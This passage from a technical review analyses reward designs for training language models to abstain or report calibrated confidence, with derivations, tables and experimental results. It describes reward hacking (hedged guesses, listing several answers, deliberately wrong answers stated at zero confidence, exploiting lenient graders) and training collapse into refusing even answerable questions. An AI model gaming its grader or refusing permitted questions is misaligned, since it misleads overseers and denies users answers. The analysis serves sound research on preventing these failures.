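| Fixed, λ = 5 | 1.17 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| 1 − 2p̂ used as the reward | 1.35 | −0.96 | 0.58 | −1.15 | 1.73 |
| TIAR | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.63 | −1.37 | 2.73 |
| KARL | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.29 | 1.73 |
| UCPO | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.59 | 0.02 | not used |

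The first two rows show that even with a fixed reward, the advantage of abstaining varies by question, because it depends on how the other attempts turned out. TIAR strengthens this effect but doesn't move the threshold. Its adjustment is positive when p̂ is below one half, which is also when abstaining has a positive advantage under the fixed reward.

The gain from TIAR is small. On AbstentionBench, it scored higher than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 question sets, in a single training run. The score combines the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. Pan and colleagues claim the best results in five of six categories, but in their detailed results TIAR ranks first without a tie in one category for Llama and two for Qwen. AbstentionBench also tests abstention on likely errors only indirectly.

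KARL does change the threshold. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt the question. An attempt then earns 1 with probability p, while an abstention earns 1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the two options are equally good when p is about 20%, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.25. If the other seven responses are all abstentions, the threshold rises to 50%, so the effective penalty depends on how often the model already abstains.

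This low threshold may explain much of the difference between KARL and the fixed reward on Natural Questions. KARL also has a two-stage schedule, described earlier, that keeps the model from abstaining too soon. The figures are percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
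| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. It scores higher for Llama up to a penalty of 1.5 per wrong answer, and for Qwen up to about 0.75. At a penalty of 1, Qwen therefore scores 6.8 points per 100 questions with the fixed reward and 2.1 with KARL. Gao and colleagues use a different reliability score, which gives KARL 51 and the fixed reward 26 on the same results. KARL's advantage held up better on the biomedical questions in BioASQ, where Llama gave 58% correct and 10% wrong answers with KARL, compared with 39% and 4% with the fixed reward.

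UCPO has no fixed threshold. For any success rate between 0 and 1, there is a share of abstentions at which γ is zero, and training pushes the model towards it. With w = 1, that share is about 53% when a third of attempts are correct, and still about 27% when five-sixths are. A fixed penalty would instead favour always answering or always abstaining on a given question. By Chow's rule, answering should be favoured over abstaining once the success rate passes the threshold, but Zeng and colleagues regard it as a flaw that fixed rewards penalize abstentions when the model is doing well.

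UCPO also skips any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. So the questions a model never gets right have no direct effect on training, even though they are the clearest cases for abstaining.

On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO got an average of 80% of its answers right, compared with 73% after training with a binary reward and 74–77% with three fixed rewards. These averages aren't adjusted for how many questions each model answered. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version trained with a binary reward on the MMLU-Redux2 questions that the UCPO model declined. It got 55% of them right, against 88% of the whole test, so the declined questions were clearly harder. But if the UCPO model would have answered them equally well, declining them was worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.2 times the reward for a correct one.

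### Who decides what is correct?

Grader errors also change how confident the model must be before answering pays off. If the grader accepts a share g of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, an answer that is correct with probability p earns full marks with probability gp + f(1 − p). The model learns to answer when this probability exceeds the threshold that applies under an error-free grader.

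If the grader accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a confidence threshold of 50% becomes 83%. If it accepts fewer than half of correct answers, abstaining always has a higher expected reward than answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. The rule-based grader required a strict text match, so it had probably rejected too many correct answers that were worded differently from the reference answer.

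A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and all correct ones, the threshold at λ = 1 falls from 50% to 37.5%. A model could also learn which wrong answers the grader tends to accept, such as long, confident ones, and exploit this. Once the grader accepts more than half of a model's wrong answers to a question, guessing at λ = 1 earns a higher expected reward than abstaining, even if the model is never right. A higher penalty makes this harder, since at λ = 9 the grader would have to accept more than 90% of the wrong answers.

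To check that their gains didn't depend on one grader, Wei and colleagues marked the CRAG answers again with two other language models. Correct minus wrong answers was 36 points with one and 40 with the other, compared with 37 originally. Pan and colleagues used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the grader in training, including when they trained that same model. They acknowledge that the grader's mistakes limit what a model can learn.

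Even an accurate grader can reward a guess. One CRAG question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found no document mentioning such a win and answered zero. The reference answer is that she has never won it, so the model earned full marks. Over many questions, the penalty for wrong answers makes such guesses worthwhile only if they are usually right, but the reward for a single answer doesn't show whether the model knew it or guessed correctly.

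### What counts as an abstention?

The simplest test for abstention checks for a fixed phrase. Zeng and colleagues counted a response as an abstention only if its answer field contained "uncertainty" or "uncertain", and graded every other response as an answer, however doubtful it sounded. This test is hard to exploit, but it gives a model no reason to hedge honestly. Since "Possibly 1998" and "1998" receive the same reward, a model could add "possibly" to every answer or to none.

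A grader that recognises abstentions in free text has to score responses such as "I don't know, but perhaps 1998". Suppose it gives 1 if the date is right and treats the response as an abstention, worth 0, if the date is wrong. With a 30% chance of being right, this hedge earns 0.3 on average, while a plain answer earns −0.4 and a plain abstention earns 0. The best strategy is then to guess every time, as under binary grading, and attach "I don't know" to each guess.

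The grader could instead check for abstention first and give the whole response 0. The hedge then scores no higher than a plain abstention, but the reward doesn't discourage the model from including the guess, so users may still see a wrong date. Grading the date as an ordinary answer removes both problems but gives no credit for the warning.

Listing several answers creates a similar loophole. If a model gives one date a 50% chance and another 30%, naming both has an 80% chance of including the right one. At λ = 1, a grader that accepts either date gives the list an expected reward of 0.6, while the more likely date alone has an expected reward of 0. Wei and colleagues told their grader to reject self-contradictory answers and to require exactly the right items when the reference is a set. Vague answers also need a rule, because "in the 1990s" is more likely to be true than "in 1998" but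 less useful.

Responses that break the required format also need a score. If they earned 0, a model could avoid the penalty for errors by never finishing its answer, and the abstention rate wouldn't count these responses. Zhang and colleagues, who retrained models with the TruthRL reward, gave invalid responses −1, the same as errors. Mohamadi and colleagues subtracted half the error penalty, so a malformed response scores lower than "I don't know" whenever λ is above 0.

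## Why can such a reward produce a model that refuses everything?

Two of the models trained with error penalties stopped answering altogether. Jha and colleagues' Granite model did so when an abstention earned 0.3 points, and Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model did so at a penalty of 20. By Chow's rule, each should still have answered any question it was likely enough to get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that training can make a model abstain even on such questions, and that the term meant to keep the model close to its starting point may do almost nothing to prevent this.

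### Two forces that vanish together

Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer, and answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where v is a number that training adjusts. If an answer would be correct with probability q, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is σ(v)m. A small increase in v changes this by σ'(v)m, where σ'(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

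Developers often subtract a second term from the reward, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For the choice between answering and abstaining, the slope of this divergence is σ'(v)(v − v₀), where v₀ is the starting value of v. The total push on v is therefore

σ'(v) [m − β(v − v₀)].

The table shows both parts for a question with m = −1, a starting answer probability of 88% and β = 0.01.

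| Probability of answering | σ'(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0099 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.00001 |

As the model stops answering, the training signal from answers and the effect of the KL term both vanish. The signal comes only from answers the model gives, and the KL term is likewise averaged over the model's own responses.

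The KL term also does little to discourage refusing everything. Moving from answering 88% of the time to never answering adds only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, to the divergence. At β = 0.01, this reduces the reward by 0.02 points per question, while each answer to the question in the table loses a whole point on average. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would help, because that version grows without limit as the answer probability approaches zero. A bonus for varied responses, another common addition to the reward, would not help, because its slope also contains σ'(v).

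### Three conditions for collapse

If every question had its own v, the shared factor would only slow training. The push on v would be zero where the bracket is zero, at v = v₀ + m/β. When β is small, this value is far above zero if answering gains points and far below zero if answering loses them, as Chow's rule requires.

But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Suppose λ = 4.5 and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering then earns an average of 0.45 points on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones, or −1.475 overall. If the model starts out about equally willing to answer both kinds, training changes any parameter that affects both equally in the direction that makes answering less likely. The model therefore becomes less willing to answer the easy questions as well. By the time it could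 learn to tell the two kinds apart, it answers too rarely to learn much from the rewards.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average probability of being correct is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions on all questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

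In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. In their simulations, which had the same two kinds of question, the model did not collapse at λ = 1, where the average probability of 55% is above the threshold. At λ = 4.5, with a strong signal of which questions were easy, the best policy would have answered 47% of questions, but the trained model answered none after 10,000 units of training time. Without the limit on the signal's range, the model learned the best policy by about that time. With the limit, the model may eventually escape the collapse, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly it must learn to separate the two kinds of question.

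The first condition is common, at least for older models. When Artificial Analysis launched its factual benchmark in 2025, only three of more than 36 models scored above zero at λ = 1. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with that penalty would at first push them towards abstaining. Their inference depends on models abstaining when they are least confident, but models also refuse for other reasons, such as safety.

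### A rising reward with disappearing answers

The collapse looks like progress on the graph that developers usually watch. In the example with easy and hard questions, suppose the model's willingness to answer falls at the same rate for both kinds.

| Behaviour | Coverage | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 88% | −1.30 |
| Partway | 50% | −0.74 |
| Later | 10% | −0.15 |
| Near the end | 1% | −0.015 |
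| Complete abstention | 0% | 0 |
| Chow's rule | 50% | 0.225 |

Once answers are rare, σ'(v) is close to the answer probability P. If answering loses D points on average, v falls at a rate of about DP, so P falls at a rate of about DP². After training time t, P is therefore about 1/(Dt), and the mean reward, −DP, is about −1/t. Doubling the training time halves the remaining loss, which resembles the diminishing returns of ordinary training. Che and colleagues prove a more careful version of this result, in which the reward may approach zero somewhat faster.

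A mean reward just below zero is ambiguous, since a model can get it by answering selectively or by refusing almost every question. If some questions are worth answering, a model that follows Chow's rule gets a positive mean reward, which random abstention cannot achieve in this example.

### How normalization removes the penalty

Dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does, creates a separate problem. Suppose a group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions, and the answer earns r. The mean reward is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

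(r − r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.65.

In such a group, the answer's advantage is positive if it is correct and negative if it is wrong, and its size is the same whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 100. If the answer is correct with probability q, its average advantage is √7(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. At λ = 4.5, the model is meant to answer only when q is above 0.82. Answering a question with q = 0.7 loses 0.65 points on average, but the average advantage is 1.06, so training encourages the model to answer.

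After normalization, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages in a group with only two distinct rewards. If k of the G responses earn the higher reward, their advantage is √((G − k)/k) and that of the others is −√(k/(G − k)), whatever the two rewards are. Each abstention in the earlier group of six wrong answers and two abstentions therefore had the same advantage, 1.73, at λ = 1 and λ = 5. The value of λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. With q = 0.7 and groups of eight, about 70% of groups contain all three when the model answers half the time, 9% when it answers a tenth of the time and 0.1% when it answers 1% of the time.

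For questions with q between one half and the intended threshold, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. If every question had its own v, the model would settle at an answer rate on these questions roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size.

Che and colleagues checked the effect by training only a four-parameter switch between answering and abstaining on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, each answer pushed the switch equally hard at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents that earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, normalization cancelled the bonus's coefficient, and training collapsed even when the researchers gradually lowered the coefficient.

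If all eight responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero. Some training methods discard such groups and generate more responses until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's average push per generated response, so it can't prevent the collapse.

Developers can skip the division, but results from other tasks are mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that models improved faster and reached higher rewards without it. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to call software tools produced the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never did without it, though its accuracy was similar in both cases.

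Subtracting the group's mean can also remove the penalty's effect. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, without dividing by the standard deviation. τ is the confidence threshold, so raising it should make the model more cautious. But if all eight responses in a group are answers, raising τ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers every reward by 0.3, and subtracting the mean removes the change. τ affects the result only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

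In one of the methods Terven and colleagues used to train Qwen3-14B, the reward used the value of τ stated in the prompt. In another, the prompts varied in the same way, but the reward always used τ = 0.75. Raising the stated τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by about 2 percentage points with both methods. This fits the explanation, but they did not test whether the missing signal was the cause.

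### A jump between −1 and −0.9

Zhang and colleagues used the TruthRL reward to train a separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model for each value of the abstention reward r on each of three question sets: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. At r = −1, the same reward as for a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At r = −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising r further to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed coverage little, and not always in the expected direction.

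Under Chow's rule, by contrast, the threshold is (1 + r)/2, so moving r from −1 to −0.9 should make the model abstain only on questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Moving r from −0.9 to 0 raises the threshold from 5% to 50% and should have a much larger effect.

Normalization probably explains much of the jump. The table shows the advantage of an abstention in two possible groups of five, the group size Zhang and colleagues used.

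| Group | r = −1 | r = −0.9 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong answers, two abstentions | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| One correct answer, two wrong, two abstentions | −0.50 | −0.44 | 0.27 |

In the first group, a difference of a tenth of a point has the same effect as a difference of a whole point. A model that often fails produces many groups like this. The value of r still matters in the second group, so normalization alone doesn't explain why coverage changed so little after the jump.

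Higher values of r gave no better control. Between r = −0.5 and r = 0.5, the intended threshold rises from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46%, even though abstaining earned a higher reward. These models still answered some questions, so the experiment is evidence that the reward controls coverage poorly, not that it leads to total refusal.

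### Collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues also fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B at λ = 4.5. The first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. For 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15–35% of the time, and for the other 20%, it was right at least 90% of the time. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalization can't have caused the result.

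In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and to 0.002% or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer these questions, the models still got 94–97% right, so they had not lost the knowledge.

A control run used the same questions but removed the reward signal from the hard ones. The model's median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model refuse the easy ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL gradient was below 0.000000001, while the control's reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

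A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although this model was more cautious at the start, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. The median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps, then returned to 100% by the end of training. The mean recovered only to 65%, so many easy questions still went unanswered. The recovery agrees with the theory's prediction of a long but temporary collapse, though a developer with a smaller budget would have stopped training before the model recovered.

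Other experiments produced collapse without a special first token. In the fixed-reward runs of Zeng and colleagues, a model abstained by writing that it was uncertain. Abstaining earned 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 points, depending on the run, while a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned 1. At 0.5 and above, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 100% of its mathematics training problems, while Qwen3-8B abstained on almost none. Before training, Llama had averaged 19% on the mathematics tests and Qwen had averaged 75%. At 0.5 points the threshold is 50%, so the first condition probably held for Llama but not for Qwen. These runs used normalized advantages, so they don't show which mechanism led Llama to abstain on every problem.

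Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar boundary without normalization. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, where it initially answered 70% of problems correctly. By Chow's rule, answering everything loses points once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3. At about 9, the models in both runs collapsed to answering at most 3% of held-out problems.

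The model at the lower penalty probably avoided refusing everything because training also improves accuracy. Answering recovers if accuracy passes the threshold while answers are still common, but not if answers disappear first. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic problems by replacing the checked reward for a valid attempt with random rewards of the same initial average value, so that better attempts received no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models with checked rewards recovered, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

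### How far does the result apply?

The proof covers a switch with four parameters. An extended version allows answers to improve during training but assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters. In an ordinary transformer, the same parameters produce both. Che and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary transformers can collapse anyway, but the experiments used one family of models, short factual questions and a training mix chosen to meet the first condition.

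Models trained with TruthRL still answer many questions. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this need not contradict their theory. First, TruthRL uses λ = 1, and at that value normalization leaves the threshold at one half. Second, its training questions may be easy enough, particularly with retrieved documents, that a model gains points by answering all of them.

The second reason doesn't fit all the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward on PopQA alone, without documents, the model answered 20% of test questions and got 71% of those right. Answering everything would have lost points. Before training, even the 37% of its answers that semantic entropy ranked as most reliable were only 47% correct. So the first condition held at the start, but the model still learned to abstain selectively.

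Terven and colleagues' models are another counterexample. The researchers trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, all above the 57% of TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly before training. After 252 updates, the different versions still answered 28–46% of TriviaQA questions on average. The best version scored only slightly above a model that always abstains, so the models had learned to be cautious without becoming very selective.

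The three conditions therefore don't make collapse inevitable in an ordinary model. A large model may have a much better signal of what it knows than the four-parameter switch, and could learn to separate easy questions from hard ones before it stops answering. It is less likely to learn this in time if the penalty is higher or a larger share of the questions is hard.

Developers can try to keep answers common while the model improves. On logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov first used a generous reward for valid attempts and then cut it. This kept the model 78–82% honest by their definition, compared with 20–47% when they used the lower reward from the start. For abstention, developers could similarly start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it later, provided the model doesn't stop abstaining in the meantime. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the abstention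 reward during training, subtracting a penalty meant to counter collapse. Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether and having the model report its confidence.

### What to log during training

Mean reward alone can't reveal a collapse, but a few other measurements can. Most come from responses the training run already generates.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
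| Accuracy before training, with abstention not allowed | It is below λ/(1 + λ), so answering everything loses points |
| Coverage, plotted beside mean reward | Coverage falls while the reward rises towards 0 and never becomes positive |
| Coverage on held-out questions the model reliably gets right | It falls along with coverage on the hard questions |
| Accuracy on those same questions when forced to answer | It stays high while the model declines to answer them |
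| Share of groups in which every response abstains | It approaches 100%, so the reward provides almost no gradient |
| Share of groups with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention | It approaches 0, so λ has almost no effect after normalization |
| Gradients of the reward and the KL term, measured separately | Both approach 0 together |

A cautious model should decline most questions if most are too hard for it, so low coverage alone isn't a warning sign. Forcing the model to answer a sample of the questions it declines shows whether it would have got them right. These checks need to begin with the first few updates. In the 1.5B runs the collapse took ten steps, so a developer who evaluated the model every hundred steps would have found it already refusing every question at the first check.

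## Should the model report its confidence instead of choosing to abstain?

A developer can have the model answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct. A program then shows the answer only if that probability is above a threshold, so the model no longer decides when to abstain. Training has to make the stated probabilities accurate. The developer or user can choose the threshold after training, whereas a model trained to abstain has a single answer rate, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Reporting confidence also removes one condition for the collapse into total refusal, because training can't reinforce abstaining if the model always answers.

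### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is highest when one states the true probability. The Brier score has this property. As a reward, it is −(s − y)², where s is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability q, its expected value is

−q(1 − s)² − (1 − q)s² = −(s − q)² − q(1 − q).

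The last term doesn't depend on s, and the term before it is zero when s = q and negative otherwise. Stating q is therefore the only optimal choice. At q = 0.7, a model loses 0.21 points on average if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Some penalties that look sensible would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. If the loss were the absolute difference between s and y, without the square, a model that is right 70% of the time would have an average loss of 0.42 if it stated 70% and 0.30 if it stated 100%.

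The logarithmic score, which gives ln s for a correct answer and ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, is also proper. Its penalty has no limit, whereas the Brier score never subtracts more than 1. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, and one given with 99.99% confidence loses 9.2.

### Why the Brier score is not enough

Under the Brier score, a model that accurately states the probability q that its answer is correct still loses q(1 − q) on average. This loss is 0.24 for an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, but zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering "banana" to "What does PGGB stand for?" and stating a confidence of 0%.

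Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four sets of mathematics and reading questions, with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the only reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. Towards the end of training, models with rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" or similar with a confidence of 0, so total refusal can return even when the model has no option to abstain.

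Adding a point for a correct answer solves the problem. The reward becomes y − (s − y)², and its expected value is

q − (s − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (s − q)².

If a model accurately reports its chance q of being correct, its average score is q², so answers that are more likely to be correct score higher. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, while a wrong answer such as "banana", reported with 0% confidence, scores 0. Giving the 30% answer but claiming 90% confidence scores −0.27 on average.

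Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and called it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They proved that any bounded proper scoring rule also works, provided that the reward for correctness is large enough. The unbounded logarithmic score fails because a deliberately wrong answer always scores better when q is very low. Limiting how close the stated confidence can get to 0 or 1 avoids this.

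If the Brier part counts twice as much as the other part, an accurate report earns 2q² − q on average, which is negative whenever q is below one half. On such hard questions, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The table shows the accuracy Tan and colleagues measured on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
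|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the Brier part reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions. The effect also varied between question sets, with accuracy hardly changing on one set of mathematics problems and falling to almost zero on another.

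Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, a correct answer given with 0% confidence scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. A model that has reached zero confidence on a question therefore gets no reward for starting to answer it correctly. If correctness were worth two points, the correct answer would score one. Equal weights did little or no harm in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, so the extra weight may matter mainly for questions the model almost never gets right.

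### One reward for every threshold

The RLCR reward is closely related to the three-way rewards for abstaining. On one of the equivalent scales given earlier, a correct answer earns 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t, where t is the confidence threshold. Suppose the program shows an answer whenever s is above t, and that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average score is then

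∫ (1 − t) dt, from 0 to s = s − s²/2 if the answer is correct

−∫ t dt, from 0 to s = −s²/2 if it is wrong.

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − s)² and −s², which is the RLCR reward. For a given answer, the correctness part is constant, so the stated confidence affects the average score only through the Brier score. The RLCR reward trains a model for all thresholds at once, rather than for a single threshold as a three-way reward does.

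Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived their reward this way after a more direct method failed. They had first put a random threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model based on it. The model's abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model abstained too often even at a threshold of 0. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar problem with penalties stated in the prompt.

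The average can give some thresholds more weight than others. Tan and colleagues proved that any positive weighting gives a proper score that also rewards better answers. Wu and colleagues tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a version of the logarithmic score. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at threshold t, the averaged reward punishes overconfidence much more harshly. A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR.

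A harsher reward can lower accuracy, which the theory doesn't predict. On the easier problems in one mathematics set, the model trained with the harsh version got 33% right, compared with 51% for the RLCR reward and 53% for a reward based only on correctness. All three rewards should favour the most accurate answer, so the drop must come from how training proceeds, not from what the reward makes optimal.

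### Experiments with stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so that some questions were much harder to answer than others. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score without a reward for correctness. To prevent deliberate errors, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each TriviaQA question first, then trained only the confidence it stated afterwards, a whole number from 0 to 10. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with the averaged reward.

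The table compares each trained model with either the untrained model or one trained with a binary reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of this measure.

| Study and test | Compared with | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Binary reward | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
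| Same model, six other question sets | Binary reward | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | Untrained | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| Same model, medical exam questions | Untrained | 50.7% → 51.6% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Same model, common-sense questions | Untrained | 68.6% → 71.6% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME mathematics | Binary reward | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
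| Same model, SimpleQA | Untrained | 6.2% → 5.8% | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

Confidence estimates improved without a large loss of accuracy in any of these tests. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the gain in accuracy there may be due to chance.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of writing about uncertainty. Asking the binary-reward model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward. The analysis lengthened the model's responses from 113 to 249 tokens. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

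In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, as a warm-up, on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

A single confidence score is less useful for a long answer, so Wu and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence in each step of a solution, which would let a program highlight the doubtful steps. They took the lowest value as the confidence in the whole solution and rewarded it according to whether the final answer was correct. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, although the training used no step-level labels.

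### Does reporting confidence prevent the collapse?

Che and colleagues tested this on the mix of easy and hard questions that had made their models refuse almost everything. The new models always answered and reported their confidence. Their reward was two points for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the reported confidence. An answer counted towards coverage if its confidence exceeded 82%, the threshold for the original penalty of 4.5.

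In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The same model had stopped answering easy questions when abstention was an available action. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

The difference comes from the training signal. The average push on the reported confidence s is 2(q − s), which depends only on how far s is from the true probability q. It doesn't shrink as the program shows fewer answers, because the model still gives an answer and a confidence for every question. In a simulation, Che and colleagues removed the signal below the threshold by giving all low reports the same score. The learned confidence then drifted to the threshold and stayed there, even though reporting the true probability was still an optimal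 choice. A proper score therefore protects against collapse only if it scores low reports differently from one another.

A small linear classifier computed these models' confidence from their activations at the end of the question, and the models did not state it in words. The experiment supports the reward, but it does not show whether confidence written as text would respond the same way on this mix of questions.

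### Calibrated but uninformative

As the hundred-question example showed, a calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the binary-reward model had an error rate of 37%, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. If it had stated 63% every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, so most of the improvement required only a lower average confidence, which can't help anyone choose which answers to withhold.

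The reward does favour distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but lowering the average confidence is easier to learn, so training may achieve little else. The AUROC is a better check, and it rose in every row of the table. On the common-sense questions, it rose from 0.54 to 0.64 while the calibration error hardly changed, so the calibration error alone would not have shown the improvement.

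The meaning of the stated confidence also depends on the grader. Damani and colleagues required an exact text match on HotpotQA, so a model trained this way learns to report the probability that its answer will match the reference. If a grader rejects 40% of correct answers because of their wording, the optimal report for an answer that is certainly correct is 60%.

### New subjects

Training on one subject improved the ranking of answers on others, but often left the confidence far too high. This was clearest on SimpleQA, where the calibration error was 0.46. The model would have that error if it stated about 52% confidence in every answer and got only 6% right. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that calibration transfers to new subjects, and compare their model's calibration error with that of much larger models.

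The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so withholding every answer would have been the right decision on 94% of them. With a threshold of 50%, the program decided correctly whether to show or withhold the answer on 54% of the questions and wrongly on 46%. Correct answers that it withheld can account for at most 6% of all questions, so it showed wrong answers to at least 40%.

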